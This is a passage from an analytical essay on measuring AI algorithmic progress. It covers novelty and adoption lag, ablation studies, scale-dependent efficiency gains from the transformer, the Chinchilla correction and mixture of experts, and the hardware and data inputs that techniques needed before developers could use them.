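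All three findings can be true because the researchers measured different things. A paper needs only one interested inventor to get its first patent citation, but a large part of a research community must cite it before it ranks among the most cited. The same paper could therefore reach a patent early and the top ranks late. Inventors are also often outsiders to the field whose work they use, and *Bias against novelty in science* reports that novel papers earned extra citations in other fields but not in their own. Finally, Wang and colleagues compared novel papers with ordinary ones, while Li and colleagues compared them with disruptive ones. Novel papers could be slower to gain recognition than ordinary papers but faster than disruptive ones.

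A disagreement about whether atypical papers are more disruptive is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues found that highly atypical papers were more likely to disrupt than conventional ones (61% versus 36%) and more likely to be recognized late. Li and colleagues later found that more atypical papers are less disruptive. Two researchers, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu, worked on both studies. The results may differ partly because the earlier study judged a paper mainly by its median pair of journals and the later one by its tenth percentile. The overall correlation in the earlier study was also only 0.05, so a small change might be enough to reverse it.

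The delay for disruptive papers may also be partly an artefact. Lin and colleagues point out that people who cite a paper soon after it appears tend to cite its sources too, while people who cite it decades later tend not to. A paper that gets most of its citations late therefore tends to have a high *D*, whether or not its idea was deep.

Patent citations are the closest of these outcomes to adoption by developers, and patents cited more novel work slightly sooner. The difference was about half a year in a wait of about ten years, in a field where researchers and companies work on much longer timescales than in AI. Together, the three studies give the lag hypothesis little support, but their settings differ too much from AI laboratories for them to be strong evidence against it.

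### Hindsight, new names and known winners

Anyone who rates the transformer today knows that it replaced the LSTM, and knowing this makes it look like a deeper idea than a forgotten rival design. Language models have the same problem if their training data include later papers about an idea they are rating. Huang's instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 listed the transformer paper and BERT as examples of disruptive work. They also included, for reference only, each paper's citation count and whether the conference had accepted it.

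Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried to limit hindsight in their own ratings. They gave a language model only titles and abstracts, told it not to use outside knowledge, and required it to quote words from the abstract to support its judgements. An audit of 38 positive labels found that all had support. However, they acknowledge that a model trained after the transformer's success might still rate those words as more significant than anyone did at the time. They recommend using models trained only on text from before the shift, which for the transformer would mean before June 2017.

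Human raters can't forget what they know, but researchers can use judgements that people made at the time. Zhao and Zhang note that in some years ICLR asked reviewers to score a paper's technical and empirical novelty separately. Those scores would reflect reviewers' conservatism and disagreements, but not knowledge of which ideas later succeeded.

Changes in vocabulary cause a different kind of error. Some text-based measures count a paper as novel if it contains words, or pairs of words, that are new to its field, so an old idea with a new name looks original. Vocabulary in language research changes quickly enough for this to matter. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues trained a keyword model on papers up to 2017 and found that about 97% of its most useful terms were different for papers from 2019 onwards. Conversely, a search for new terms could miss what changed in the 2017 sparse mixture of experts,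 because it kept the name of the 1991 design.

Raters can reduce this error by comparing unnamed descriptions of how each method works. They also need a fixed point of comparison, because by looking back far enough they can find a precursor to almost any idea, as Morris did for his four breakthroughs. A sensible choice is standard practice in leading systems just before the idea was first stated, together with the published alternatives of the time.

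Narrow questions also help people agree. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues asked two people to label about 100 abstracts by whether the method relied on recurrence. On papers that both considered relevant, their kappa was about 0.83. Agreement was surely high partly because this question is easier than asking how disruptive a paper is, which is a reason to ask easier questions. The definition of a conceptual insight supplies three: did the advance change what the system learns, what it learns from, or the principle by which it learns?

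Raters will get the wrong result for RLHF if they choose the wrong predecessor. The answer to the first two questions is yes if they compare it with ordinary language models, but no if they compare the InstructGPT paper with Christiano and colleagues' work on games and robots. For the sparse mixture of experts, the first two answers are no and only the third is debatable. If raters disagree on the third, researchers should record the disagreement and test the lag hypothesis under both answers.

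## Measuring how large and how general the gain is

An advance's novelty doesn't determine its usefulness, so raters also need to know how much it improved the systems that used it and how widely the improvement holds. Both judgments depend on the advance having caused the improvement, which is often unclear because laboratories usually change many things between one model and the next.

### Whether the technique caused the gain

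The standard check is an ablation, in which researchers train a system with and without one component and compare the results. If they keep the system's size and training data the same, the component is the most likely cause of any difference.

Developers often omit this check. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The reports contained 73 claims that a change to architecture or training was new. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, while 20 came with a comparison in which other things had also changed, and 34 came with none. Only four reports mentioned more than one training run, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards did, so readers can't tell a small gain from a lucky run.

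Language models did the coding for this study and no person has checked it, although a script confirmed that the quoted passages were in the reports. An untested change may still work, but if most changes go untested, some of those in successful models probably do nothing. A researcher who lists advances from descriptions of leading models could count those changes as useful ideas that were adopted quickly.

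Untested changes are a concern because proposed changes often don't work. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They measured pretraining loss, performance on three language tasks after further training, and translation from English to German. Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference.

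The changes that helped were mostly of three kinds. Some were minor, such as new normalization formulas or activation functions (the simple formulas that transform numbers inside a layer). Others added parameters or made the model slower. Researchers had developed the third kind, including the mixture of experts, in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This suggests that some gains depend on software details that researchers elsewhere would not reproduce.

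Narang and colleagues checked whether faulty code or poor settings explained the modifications' weak results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 still did worse than the standard transformer.

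Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unmodified model three times to see how much its average score on 12 language tests varied by chance. Six modifications then scored clearly higher than the unmodified model, six scored clearly lower, and seven did not clearly differ from it. But testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false positive. After a correction for this, only two of the six improvements remained significant. One of those two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

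All seven promising modifications that Zhao and colleagues managed to train at 3 billion parameters beat the unmodified model, though they ranked differently than in the small experiments. The small experiments were therefore better at showing whether a change helped than which change helped most. Even this is uncertain, because the team trained the larger unmodified model only once.

Both studies used the same training settings for every modification. This is a fair test of a local change, which should work with the settings that suited the old component, but it may reject a conceptual insight only because the rest of the system was kept fixed. One of the worst-performing modifications in the Tencent experiments came from the Kimi team at the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which had reported benefits in a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The results could conflict because of the difference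 in scale, the shared settings, or how Zhao and colleagues implemented the method.

### Gains that grow with computation

A compute-equivalent gain can depend on the amount of computation, although it is often given as a single number. If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance and the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*), then the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). The table shows two hypothetical methods, one with a constant gain and one with a gain that grows with *C*.

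| Old method's computation (FLOP) | Gain from A | Computation A needs | Gain from B | Computation B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 25 | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

A university that compared A and B at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would keep A and discard B, while a company that compared them at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would find B more than 12 times as efficient as A.

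Gains can grow in this way because of how loss falls as computation increases. For many methods the loss is close to

*L* = *E* + *aC*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *E* is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls. If a new method has a better constant *a* but the same exponent, its gain is the same at every scale. If it has a larger exponent, β, one can set the two losses equal and solve for the computation the new method needs, which gives

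*f*(*C*) = *kC*<sup>1 − α/β</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. Since β is larger than α, the gain grows with *C*.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these values, the formula gives a gain proportional to about *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, so the transformer's advantage almost doubles whenever computation grows tenfold.

### Two changes and most of the measured progress

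Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Placing normalization before each layer's main operations instead of after them gave the largest efficiency gain, 1.87 times. Replacing an older optimizer with a modern one gave 1.67 times, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

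The changes produced a much smaller gain together than multiplying their separate estimates predicts. The predicted total gain, including the move from the LSTM to an early transformer, was 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one modern component at a time can similarly exaggerate its contribution. Changes that look local may also depend on one another.

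The ablations left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained, so the team tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each type, and a "retro" transformer with the four later changes reversed. The retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so the later changes gave roughly the same gain at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as the models grew. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 levels of computation gave the transformer an advantage of about 77 times over the LSTM.

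For 2023, the researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and reconstructed a 3,360-fold total gain. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction for a further 3.7. Everything else gave a factor of about 2.6, including an assumed factor of two for the mixture of experts. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, or 88% together.

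These figures come from the paper's latest revision. The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives a total gain of 6,930 times, with close to 90% from scale-dependent advances. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses an earlier version, quotes 21,400 times for 2017 to 2025. The total has changed a lot between versions, but scale-dependent advances account for most of it in each.

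The estimated total gain is unstable because it depends on extending curves from tiny models to more than 10,000 times as much computation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of it. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow its gap with the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long considered one simple optimizer much worse for transformers than a modern alternative, until a study found settings that removed most of the difference.

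Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the transformer's gain from the computation figures in the original transformer paper, without extending any curves. In English-to-German translation, the strongest earlier system, which combined several models, took 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. A single transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, a gain of about 23 times. A comparison between larger systems gave about 52 times. Their range of 20 to 50 is below Gundlach and colleagues' 77, but both estimates are far above the gain from any single component in the ablations.

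Sanderson and colleagues also trained small transformers at two sizes to test their division of advances into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent". The compute-independent changes they tried gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. The difference between the two sizes is in the predicted direction, but none of these changes clearly helped, so the experiment only mildly supports the claim that they help at large scale.

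### Disagreement over the mixture of experts

In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture of experts as a constant doubling of efficiency over a dense network, which runs all its parameters for every token. This may be an underestimate. They took the factor of two from other studies instead of testing it themselves, because mixtures of experts are hard to train and compare at small scales.

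Sanderson and colleagues prefer a figure of about seven, from a Google experiment in which the two kinds of network used equal computation per token. They also calculate 11 by comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, but those models also differed in their chips and in many other techniques. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with computation. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about a rule for setting learning rates, gives another estimate.

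| Source | Gain over a dense network | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2, treated as constant | Various earlier studies |
| Sanderson and colleagues | About 7 | Equal computation per token |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | 3.38 | Up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Forethought, citing one study | 7 | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
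| Forethought, citing another study | 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP |

The estimates can't all lie on one rising curve, because the largest comes from the smallest scale in the table. Both studies that Forethought cites found a growing gain, but their estimates of its size differ. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have since found better ways to choose the number of experts as models grow, and that this might make the gain scale-dependent. If the gain at 2023 scale was sevenfold rather than twofold, and if it grows with computation, scale-dependent advances would account for well over 90% of the reconstructed progress. The mixture of experts would then be a third large contributor, alongside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

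### Gains that efficiency cannot express

All of these estimates concern pretraining loss. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories, only some of which reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture of experts, optimizers | The transformer's own gain, then probably less than 10 times since 2018 |
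| Ability to handle long texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, splitting work across chips | Perhaps 20 times over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Material from paid experts, text that other models generate | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | RLHF, reasoning, images and sound, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

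Byrnes tests the scheme on nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, a better learning algorithm 5, optimization 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account could be right. But if they are roughly correct, data contributed more than any other category, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect.

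The last category is the hardest to compare with the others because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, a compute-equivalent gain may be undefined if the old method stops improving before it matches the new one. For example, more pretraining might never make a text predictor as good at following instructions as a model trained with RLHF. An efficiency measure therefore works worst for the advances most likely to be conceptual insights.

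One way around this is to measure performance on tasks instead of loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the improvement from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to that from ten times more pretraining, though reasoning models also cost far more to run. The size of such a gain depends on which tasks are chosen, because reasoning helps a great deal with hard mathematics problems and much less with recalling facts.

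OpenAI's chief scientist has defended loss as the common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other methods in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of data. If so, an advance that leaves loss unchanged is at most a better way to use what pretraining has already produced.

Kaplan replied that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists some of the evidence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3.

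Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the recent progress in these models therefore seems not to show up in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models.

A small increase in loss can accompany a large drop in accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one replacement for the standard attention formula raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on language tests by 16 percentage points. A ranking by loss would have placed this modification close to the unmodified model.

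### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes faster algorithmic progress than these outside estimates suggest. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computation, sometimes about 2 times, and very occasionally about 10 times. He guessed that together these improvements made training about four times more efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a gain of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

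Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure, partly because it seems to imply at least a 3,000-fold improvement in seven years, in addition to the gain from the transformer. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might use its chips at 60% of capacity, buy more, and fall to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold gain. An outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% use would count part of the same growth twice by adding that gain.

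Kaplan went further in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest computation, which supports this claim. If models improve without much larger training runs, a growing advantage from the transformer can't be the main cause. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

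Kaplan and Gundlach et al. could both be right. Kaplan was describing recent capabilities, which include the effects of reinforcement learning, while Gundlach et al. were describing pretraining loss up to 2023, with no change in data. Pretraining progress may also have sped up since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss figures alone don't show how much of this speedup came from algorithms, data or larger training runs.

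Outsiders can't check which techniques produced Anthropic's gains either. The evaluation organization METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that the total gain is large, but poor evidence about whether it came from many increments or a few insights.

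Published rates of progress also depend heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, puts the yearly reduction at 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computation for their abilities and so make later models look extremely efficient.

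Even a perfectly measured gain can depend on the baseline if it grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more computation each time. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all compared with a dense transformer, because that gain is assumed to be twofold at every scale. The developer has invented nothing, so a rising rate of "algorithmic progress" need not mean that researchers are finding more ideas.

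### Generality across implementations, scales and domains

An advance that works in other people's software may still fail at other amounts of computation or on other kinds of problem.

Minor changes transfer well across implementations. Newer activation functions and normalization formulas were among the few modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' codebase, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments they gave modest gains that hardly changed with scale. Their simplicity probably helps, since another team has fewer details to get wrong. Wide use across laboratories is therefore weak evidence that an advance is a conceptual insight, and may even be slight evidence against it.

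A method's effect at one scale may not carry over to another. Zhao and colleagues found that one method helped at 1.2 billion parameters, but models using it failed to train at 3 billion. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could also make small models worse and large ones better.

The transformer is the clearest example of generality across domains. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation. In 2021, Narang and colleagues described it as the standard architecture for sequences and cited its first uses in vision. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, also relies on attention, along with operations its developers designed for protein geometry. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs as computation grew, and they cite a 2021 study that found the same pattern in speech. That makes it less likely that the growing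 gap in their experiments is peculiar to text or to their training settings.

Breadth across domains is better evidence of a conceptual insight than the other two kinds of generality, because translation, images and proteins have so little in common that a trick for one would rarely help with the others. It is still imperfect evidence, since modern optimizers work in nearly every domain even though many are refinements of older ones. Breadth also takes years to appear, so raters who use it risk reintroducing hindsight bias. They could limit this bias by counting only the domains researchers had tried by a fixed time after the start date.

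### Whether a growing gain marks a deep idea

The Chinchilla correction shows that an advance is not necessarily an insight because its gains grow with scale, or an increment because its gains are constant. The transformer does fit that pattern, since it is both a famous idea and the largest source of scale-dependent gains.

Under the 2020 rule (Kaplan et al.), a hundredfold increase in computation meant making the network about 29 times larger and training it on about 3.5 times as much text. Under the corrected rule, both grow about tenfold. Later researchers traced the error to testing on small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and failing to adjust one training setting for model size. The correction gave models more of the same kind of text without changing what they learn or the principle by which they learn. By the three questions for judging novelty, it is an engineering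 increment.

Its gain nevertheless grows rapidly. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs,

*L* = 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup> + 1.69,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second is the loss from having too little text. The old rule adds text so slowly that the second term hardly falls, and more and more of the computation goes into a network that has too little to learn from.

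The gain from switching rules is about 1.0 at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup>, 3.7 at the 2023 level and 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>. At large scales, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 with each tenfold increase in computation, compared with about 1.9 for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Growth with scale is not a reliable sign of conceptual depth, because by that measure correcting an exponent would be a deeper idea than the transformer.

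The learning-rate rule in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* is a second example. It lets developers tune the learning rate once on a small model and then calculate the right value for larger ones. Its advantage over an already strong method grew steadily with scale and reached 1.58 times at 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Like the Chinchilla correction, it adjusts how a setting changes as models grow. Any error in such a rule does more harm the further developers extend it, so a growing gain may mean only that the old rule was wrong. In the same experiments, the benefits of two architectural changes shrank with scale, although both still made training more stable.

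The gain from a conceptual insight also doesn't have to grow with computation. Nobody has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes as computation increases. Forethought gives a good reason to expect it to grow: a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them. But the evidence is only suggestive, and an experiment to measure the change would have to account for all the earlier stages of training.

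Raters should therefore record scale dependence separately from novelty. For each advance, they could estimate the gain at the scale of leading systems on the start date and on the adoption date. If the gain was close to one on the start date and large on the adoption date, developers had a good reason to wait, even if the idea was simple.

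## Finding what else a technique needed before it could be used

Developers also have good reason to wait if they lack suitable data, chips that run the technique at a reasonable speed, software that spreads it across those chips, or a way to keep its training stable.

### Splitting a lag in two

To measure how long a technique had to wait before it could be used, researchers can list the data, computation, chips, software and supporting algorithms it needed. For each item, they record the date when a leading developer could first have used enough of it, which can be much later than its invention. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates graphics processors (GPUs) to the 1970s, but researchers began training neural networks on them only in the 2000s.

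The latest date on the list matters most. Hooker applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to computer science, after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families: many things have to go right for an idea to succeed, and one deficiency is enough to make it fail. If so, a technique has to wait for its last missing input, and

adoption lag = (last arrival − start date) + (adoption date − last arrival).

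The time between a technique's proposal and its use is the wait for the last thing it needed plus the work that remained after that. Suppose a technique proposed in 2015 needs a dataset from 2012, a chip from 2016 and software from 2019, and a leading model uses it in 2020. The wait is four years, from 2015 to 2019, and the remaining work took one year. The dataset doesn't lengthen the wait because it already existed in 2015.

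It is hard to tell what a technique needed, because something new nearly always appears shortly before a success and looks necessary in hindsight. Researchers' statements from the time are a useful check, although people tend to list the obstacles that their own paper removes. An experiment that tries the old idea with and without the new input is better evidence. Without such an experiment, the need is only an inference and should be listed as one.

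### Six breakthroughs and the age of their datasets

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross counted how many years before each of six famous results the main algorithm was published and the main dataset became available.

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov (1997) | 14 | 6 |
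| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object classification (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player (2015) | 23 | 2 |
| Mean | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The algorithms' ages add up to 109 years and the datasets' to 16, which gives the means in the last row. Wissner-Gross concluded that data might have been the limiting factor, and that building good datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

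Six cases are few, and he chose them because they were famous successes, so the list has no dataset that led to nothing. To show that data were the bottleneck, one would have to start from a list of new datasets and count how many led to a breakthrough within, say, three years.

The dataset ages would also be short even if no one had ever had to wait for data, because developers generally use the newest and largest dataset they can get. Google gathered its translation data in the year of the breakthrough, which gives an age of zero. If the project had finished two years later, Google could have gathered newer pages, and the age would still have been zero.

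The algorithms, on the other hand, look older than they were, because in five of the six cases Wissner-Gross counts from the original algorithm even though he describes the system as using a "variant" of it. He counts 23 years for the Atari player, starting from Q-learning, a general method of reinforcement learning, rather than from the version that could learn from screen images.

The comparison leaves out computation. GoogLeNet was a deep convolutional network, and Hooker blames the long neglect of such networks largely on unsuitable chips. GPUs and the ImageNet collection of labelled images came into use within a few years of each other, so either could explain the short gap before GoogLeNet.

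Wissner-Gross also suggested in the essay that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams or write long creative works within a few years. Machines did learn to pass such exams, but they used far more computation and the transformer, which appeared the next year. Perhaps the algorithms of 2016 could have done it too with enough data and computation, but nobody has tested this.

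### Old ideas and new data

Morris credits each of the four breakthroughs he lists to a new source of data: ImageNet for AlexNet, the web for the transformer, human labels for RLHF, and answer-checking programs for reasoning models. He suspects that the architecture hardly mattered. Without the transformer, researchers might have used LSTMs or another architecture and learned much the same from the same text.

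The transformer is a poor fit for this account, because the data had been available for years before there was an architecture that made good use of them. It beat its rivals on existing translation tasks, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, so its first advantage did not come from new data. The 2005 translation system in Wissner-Gross's table had already used more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages, more than the 1.4 trillion on which DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022. Before the transformer appeared, Shazeer and colleagues were also training LSTM-based models on 829 million words of news and hoped to train on a trillion.

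Morris's best evidence that architectures are interchangeable is a project that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a network that carries a running summary of the text forward. The adjusted model performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. Other comparisons partly support this. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared models of 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba, a state-space model, had a perplexity of 17.06, close to the transformer's 16.85. But at extracting particular facts from web pages, Mamba scored 41% and the transformer 67%. Both models had learned from the same text, so the architecture mattered a good deal for that task.

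RLHF fits Morris's description better, since human preferences were a new source of data for language models. But a lack of preference data can't explain when RLHF appeared. People could have compared pairs of texts in any decade, and Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style. In 2017 researchers lacked a language model worth steering, and they had RLHF working on GPT-2 the same year OpenAI released it. If a laboratory can order data once it knows what to ask for, collecting the data is part of developing the method. Data should count as a missing input only if collecting them was impossible or far too expensive.

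Morris's slogan that there are no new ideas, only new datasets, also depends on what counts as an idea. Finding a way to train language models on human preferences changed what they learn from, so it is a conceptual insight even if the mathematics is old.

### Ideas that suit the available chips

Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. In 1963, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter should change. It was reinvented twice, and by 1989 researchers had used it to train convolutional networks, but most of the field didn't accept deep networks until the 2010s.

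In Hooker's account, the chips were the main obstacle. Ordinary processors (CPUs) fetch data and instructions through a narrow channel, and the large matrix multiplications in a neural network quickly use up its capacity. GPUs, originally made for graphics, carry out many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Some researchers had called for parallel hardware in the 1980s, and several groups built it, but those groups had too few customers to continue.

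Until the mid-1990s, the main AI programming languages were LISP and Prolog, which suited systems that reason with logical rules. People who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to write them in low-level languages.

The argument is easier to make about the past than to test on ideas that are still neglected. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. That explains why few people pursued them, but it isn't evidence that they would have succeeded on better hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another. Chips built for transformers may be putting text diffusion at a disadvantage, or it may be a worse method.

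*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that manufacturers have announced but not yet released. But Hooker estimates that designing a chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. It is often cheaper to rewrite the idea to suit existing chips, as researchers did for both the mixture of experts and linear attention.

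### Mixture of experts

The 1991 mixture-of-experts design ran every expert, so it saved no computation. According to Wissner-Gross, IBM's Watson used a variant in 2011, so the idea had not been forgotten. In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013), Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network but still ran all the experts. They wrote that running only the top few in each layer was the necessary next step.

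Shazeer and colleagues took that step in January 2017 and listed five reasons earlier attempts to run only part of a network had failed. These were the chips and datasets already described, slow connections between chips, the extra loss terms needed to control the gate, and small batches.

The team had to adapt the mixture-of-experts layer to GPUs, which are efficient only when they process many examples together. If the gate sends each of *b* examples to *k* of *n* experts, each expert receives about *kb*/*n* examples. With 1,024 examples, 256 experts and *k* = 4, that is 16. The team therefore kept one copy of each expert and sent it examples from every GPU in the cluster. With 32 GPUs each processing 1,024 examples, each expert would receive 512. To make up for slow connections, the team gave the experts large hidden layers, so that each did more arithmetic for every number sent across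 the network.

This worked, and the largest model had 137 billion parameters. But *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes the following years as relatively quiet, because researchers were concentrating on the transformer. Part of the delay was therefore due to neglect of the technique.

In June 2020, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues wrote in *GShard* that common software gave little help with splitting a model across chips, and that any change to the architecture meant rewriting the communication between chips. They extended a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) to handle the splitting and communication automatically. A developer could then write the model as if for one very large chip and add a few notes on how to divide it. With this system, they trained a 600-billion-parameter transformer with experts in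 four days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips.

In *Switch Transformers* (January 2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer named complexity, communication costs and unstable training as the remaining barriers to wide use of mixture-of-experts models. They sent each token to one expert, although the 2017 team had thought that a gate needed at least two to learn from. Storing the model's numbers at low precision was faster but made training collapse, so they used high precision only inside the gate. This kept training stable at 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 for high precision throughout.

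| What the mixture of experts needed | When it came |
|---|---|
| A layer that runs only a few of its experts | January 2017 |
| Full batches and less communication per calculation | January 2017 |
| Software that divides the model across chips | June 2020 |
| Simpler routing and stable low-precision training | January 2021 |

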